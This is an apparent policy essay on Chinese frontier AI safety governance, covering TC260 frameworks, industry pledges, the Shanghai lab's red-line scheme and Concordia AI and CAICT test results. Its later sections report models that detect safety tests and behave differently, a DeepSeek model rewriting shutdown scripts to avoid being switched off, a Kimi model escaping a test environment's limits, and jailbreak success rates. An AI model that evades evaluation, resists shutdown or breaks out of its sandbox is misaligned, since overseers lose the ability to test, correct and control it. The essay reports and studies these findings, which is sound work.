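In the May 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Sheehan also recalled asking some of the people who worked on the texts what the safety passages in Framework 2.0 reflected. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Their answer is fairly credible because it is too modest to be propaganda. It also fits the later texts, since Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* article on human survival both went further.

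Sheehan and Singer's claims are more modest than their headlines may suggest. They wrote in 2025 that control over political content had driven China's binding AI rules and would probably remain the top priority, and that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". More boldly, they expect China to turn its own AI risk framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with the voluntary framework that its standards institute, NIST, published in January 2023.

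Concordia AI has a stake in this reading, because it promotes AI safety in China and advises companies on it. But it regularly reports disappointing news. For example, its *AI Safety in China #21* found that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks.

The obvious objection to reading much into the documents' wording is that a committee can add "human survival" to a list of principles without spending any money or delaying any products.

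### Words without duties

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from people who hope they are wrong. Singer also co-wrote *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 essay in AI Frontiers about the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". At the time, the Association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It could not set such a threshold or find out whether anyone had crossed it. The essay concludes that the Association, like the wider Chinese system, had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

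Zhang Linghan directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview summarised by ChinAI (2026), Zhang said that Chinese frontier regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". The reporting is also doubtful, because no rule clearly obliges a laboratory to tell the state about a dangerous model it has not released.

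One reply is that regulators can't demand tests that don't work yet. Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere, and a pass mark on a test that nobody trusts would achieve little. This is a good reason not to set pass marks, but it doesn't explain why there is no duty at all. China could avoid the problem as California and the European Union did, by making developers assess the risks themselves and explain how they did it.

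### Whose control?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project wrote in 2025 partly to answer Sheehan and Singer. Singer had described a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks, citing a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville found that ten of the 17 had also helped write the generative AI standard, which puts political content first among its risks. He considers the standard a better guide than the pledge to what these companies mean by "safety".

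Colville also looked at sample test questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped create. Some check whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or academic research as a possible form of extremism. He then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek listed none and produced text praising the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model listed some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

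Sacha Halter, who translated the security minister's September 2026 essay for the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, similarly concluded that the Party worried mostly about its own hold on politics. Halter wrote that China's technology bosses and leaders stayed discreet while American executives were calling for a slowdown.

Colville has shown convincingly what Chinese companies must test for, but officials may have fears that those tests don't cover. A government interested only in censorship would have little reason to publish pages on models that hide their abilities from evaluators, as TC260 did a year after Colville wrote. Fear of losing political control is also compatible with fear of losing control of AI, since a runaway AI would not obey the Party.

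Political control may still make China less safe by taking up laboratories' time. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones. He links this to their workload, since they already have so many regulatory obligations that they don't add voluntary tests. American laboratories have historically had few obligations and put more effort into voluntary testing. If he is right, the question banks on socialist values take up time that engineers could have spent testing models for deception or biological weapons risks, whatever officials believe about those risks.

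Colville adds that some AI safety researchers consider empowering authoritarian governments a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, parts of China's safety regime increase that risk.

### Powerful but governable

Chinese policymakers "largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's version of a September 2026 Straits Times report. Chinese leaders' comparisons support this, since they involve things people have long known how to manage. Ding Xuexiang spoke of a car that needs brakes, and Xi of a horse that should run both fast and steadily.

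The companies seem to expect something similar, general AI that can do human work but is not yet superintelligent. If AI will be about as clever as a good employee, it makes sense to supervise it like one, with limited permissions, records of what it does and a person who answers for it. The May 2026 guidelines on agents take roughly this approach. Such supervision would be much less useful for a system that understood its work far better than its supervisors did.

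Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, thinks that talk of existential risk has spread much less in China than in Berkeley. The *Qiushi* article is the strongest evidence against this reading, but even it doesn't call for slowing down. Someone can believe both that AI could escape control and that competent officials will prevent it, and the principle of "preventing loss of control" rests on both beliefs.

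American and European governments also let companies build ever stronger models, so the lack of a Chinese limit on training is weak evidence that the Chinese government is unconcerned about the risks. Chinese officials also don't all share one view. After the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model became clear in the spring of 2026, some people told Sheehan that Chinese officials saw it as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, while others said the officials they met were badly shaken.

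### Pledges in Seoul, Beijing and Shanghai

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish how they would judge when a model's risks were intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level. By October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance among the other signatories was uneven.

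The Chinese pledge of December 2024 closely resembles the Seoul text. An industry alliance linked to CAICT published it, and the signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association presented a version with a little more on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from this second round.

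DeepSeek's absence is hard to interpret, though it looked bad. The company may have changed its mind about safety, or it may have seen little point in signing much the same text twice. Neither version sets a penalty for breaking it, and signing both would not by itself make a company safer than DeepSeek.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, came closer to what the Seoul signatories had promised. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models.

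The framework covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger it has two lines. A yellow line marks an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept. The position of a model relative to those lines determines what its developer should do:

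| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green | Release it normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

In the first round of tests, every recent model was in the green or yellow zone. The laboratory ran some of them with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took the results as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging on the risks they study and the methods they use.

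The laboratory updated its analysis in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) because the models were changing so fast. It bases the work on the "AI-45° Law", its name for the idea that safety should keep pace with capability.

The red zone is the only clear instruction to stop in any prominent Chinese scheme, but the laboratory can't impose it on anyone. A commercial developer whose model crossed a red line could still release the model. The scheme's best chance of wider influence is through TC260, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs the committee's working group on AI safety.

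### What Concordia AI's monitoring found

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first of its kind in China. It tests models from 15 developers, Chinese and foreign, and gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the results up to the third quarter of 2025, the highest score that any model had reached rose in every area within a year:

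| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50 percent |
| Biological risks | 38 percent |
| Cyber offence | 31 percent |
| Chemical risks | 17 percent |

These figures track the worst model, so they don't mean that the typical model became 50 percent more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low. DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's scores rose early and then fell in some areas, including cyber offence. The Chinese companies therefore made these improvements before TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle, or while it was still drafting the text.

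The reported results were worse in 2026. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that in the first quarter safeguards against misuse had been improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform in July, so a change of method may account for part of the increase.

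Half a year after TC260 announced its principle on loss of control, Concordia AI found no progress on this kind of safety. This matters for judging how much official texts influence developers. But Concordia AI's platform also covers American developers, who have no reason to follow TC260, so the result probably reflects the difficulty of the problem more than Chinese developers' compliance. Making sure that an agent won't resist a shutdown on the fortieth step of a task is much harder than teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve gas.

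The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* also describes Chinese models that detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. This makes good safety scores less reliable than bad ones. A researcher quoted in the article thinks test detection is a bigger problem in China, because Western laboratories such as Anthropic have invested in research on it while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability.

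### CAICT's tests

Companies register for CAICT's tests, and those that take part can get a certificate. CAICT scheduled the first 2026 round for June and July, with tests of coding models, agents, AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies build large models. One test measures how much coding an AI can do on its own. This could help monitor recursive self-improvement, though CAICT lists the test under infrastructure.

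The 2025 cyberattack tests are the most informative so far. They covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. When testers used advanced tricks to get attack code, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. When testers asked them to turn existing code into something malicious, the models resisted in 53.7 percent of cases (Concordia AI). In another test, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it.

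CAICT deserves credit for publishing results that embarrass the industry its ministry promotes. But it anonymised most of them, as ChinAI notes, so a bank choosing a coding model can't tell which two of the 15 models were high risk, and publication puts little pressure on the unnamed developers.

The tests reflect the ministry's priorities. CAICT had ranked loss of control below data leaks from chatbots. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a new state-led benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Officials who considered runaway AI an urgent danger would presumably have started with other concerns. But CAICT had restored loss of control and deception to its own benchmark that February, so the ministry's testers are at least preparing to measure them.

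### What four companies did in autumn 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek a failing grade. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on published information and a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

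Secrecy lowers a company's grade even if it tests its models carefully behind closed doors. DeepSeek also had company: America's xAI and France's Mistral failed too, and existential safety was the weakest category across the whole industry. Mistral came last although Europe has the strictest law, so duties on paper don't guarantee good practice either. (The European Commission could not yet fine anyone when the index came out.)

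Four Chinese companies then took steps that went beyond any Chinese rule.

By early September Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release usually lets a developer watch how the first users behave before making the model available to everyone. The last stage is irreversible for an open-weight model, so staging helps only if the company is willing to stop before it.

In October, ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, told its staff it was creating a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department is meant to make agents safer, keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and work with outside evaluators. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), no other frontier laboratory in China has a department like it. The plan was described in an internal email, and it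 is too early to know how many people the department will have or whether it can delay a product.

Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the successor to the model that got around a British test environment's limits in August. The new model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

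This is a real sacrifice, since customers also pay for models that find flaws. But K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than its predecessor, so the filter slowed the increase without stopping it. Moonshot also says it only wants to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it can release a more dangerous model once someone else's is more dangerous.

DeepSeek, which skipped the second pledge, paid for the most thorough public test of any of the four companies. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed the tests and ran them through the model's ordinary programming interface, without access to its inner workings. The two sides fixed the fee beforehand, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the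 findings, but a tester that hopes for more work still has some reason to be lenient.

DeepSeek's model was less capable of dangerous things than the best open and closed models in all five areas, and much safer than its predecessor. It could help someone find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it outscored human experts on some tests and might help with practical laboratory problems.

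Its safeguards were weaker. Under jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, or extra protection around the model, restored 18 to 47 points. In tests of loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, and in 12 percent with guardrails.

The guardrails matter most to users of DeepSeek's own service. Anyone who runs the open weights can leave them out, in which case the 40 percent figure applies. That figure is uncertain because the model often identified the shutdown tests as tests. It may have behaved better than it would in real use, or imitated stories about disobedient machines in its training data.

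### Why the companies acted

These measures count against the simplest sceptical view, that Chinese talk about extreme risk changes nothing. But official texts may not have caused them, since companies had other reasons to act, including the summer's incidents, nervous foreign customers and possible new rules.

European law may also have influenced DeepSeek's test. Its title contains the European term "systemic risk", and its five areas match the risks in the EU's code of practice almost exactly, if one counts biology and chemistry separately. TC260's framework is organised differently. Concordia AI also says the European AI Office had invited it to a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. DeepSeek's reasons are not public, but a company that wants to sell in Europe needs an assessment like this one. Nobody in China asks for one, though The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards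 allow developers to hire outside assessors.

Four companies are also a small part of the industry. Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Most of them are too weak to pose extreme risks, but a developer that wants to catch up quickly may not copy Moonshot's filter.

### Which concerns become rules

The frameworks aren't binding, but people who take them seriously argue that Chinese regulators often try out ideas in non-binding texts before writing rules. This is a good argument, and the record since 2020 partly supports it.

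| Concern | Early soft text | Later duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | Party outline, December 2020 | Binding rules, December 2021 and November 2022 |
| Human control of AI | Ethics norms, September 2021 | A criterion in ethics reviews, March 2026 |
| Unlabelled AI content | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | New labelling standards in force by October 2025 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Rule on AI companions, in force July 2026 |
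| AI that automates cyberattacks | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Draft export controls, October 2026 |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | TC260-003, February 2024 | None specific to AI developers |
| AI that deceives people or copies itself | TC260-003, February 2024 | None |

The rule on AI companions came fastest. TC260's framework warned about emotional dependence in September 2025, and ten months later platforms with more than 100,000 monthly users had to submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. But the framework probably didn't cause the rule, because the officials behind both texts were reacting to the same stories about lonely users and children.

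A list of soft texts that led to rules also exaggerates how well such texts predict rules. Nearly every binding Chinese AI rule had a softer forerunner, but that doesn't mean most soft warnings lead to a rule. TC260 listed 26 risks in Framework 1.0 alone, and many of them have produced no new duty. TC260-003 included a warning about long-term risks, but the committee dropped it when turning the document into a national standard.

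The concerns that became rules were ones where people were already being hurt or deceived, or where the Party saw a threat to its control of information. Inspectors could also check compliance fairly easily, by looking for a label or asking for a form. Deception by frontier models so far meets none of these conditions. It has mostly affected researchers whose experiments went wrong, and labels would not prevent that.

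Timing may matter as well. In ChinaTalk, Sheehan divided Chinese internet policy into three phases, which he calls "control, harness, govern". The state first controlled online speech, then used the internet to modernise the economy, and only later dealt with wider effects such as monopolies and the misuse of personal data. For AI, he dates the control phase to 2021–2023. The government has since been promoting AI throughout the economy, and he sees the April 2026 rule on AI companions as the start of the govern phase. On this account, the lack of rules on extreme risk in 2024 or 2025 would be expected even from a worried government.

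In the same conversation, Julian Gewirtz recalled that Beijing left its internet giants alone for years as long as they carried out the required censorship, then cracked down on the whole sector at once over financial, social and political risks. He expects something similar for AI. Such a crackdown would be evidence against the sceptics' view, though it might come only after a serious accident.

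The draft export controls are the best current test of these predictions. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, because foreigners could use them against critical infrastructure or government systems (AsiaOne). This concern took about two years to move from TC260's framework to a draft of legally binding rules. But the draft focuses on what foreigners may have, which fits the security ministry's concerns better than TC260's. Within China, courts may be the first to hold developers responsible, since the Supreme People's Court's commentary, which Yablonskaya analyses, ties developers' duty of care to how autonomous their AI is.
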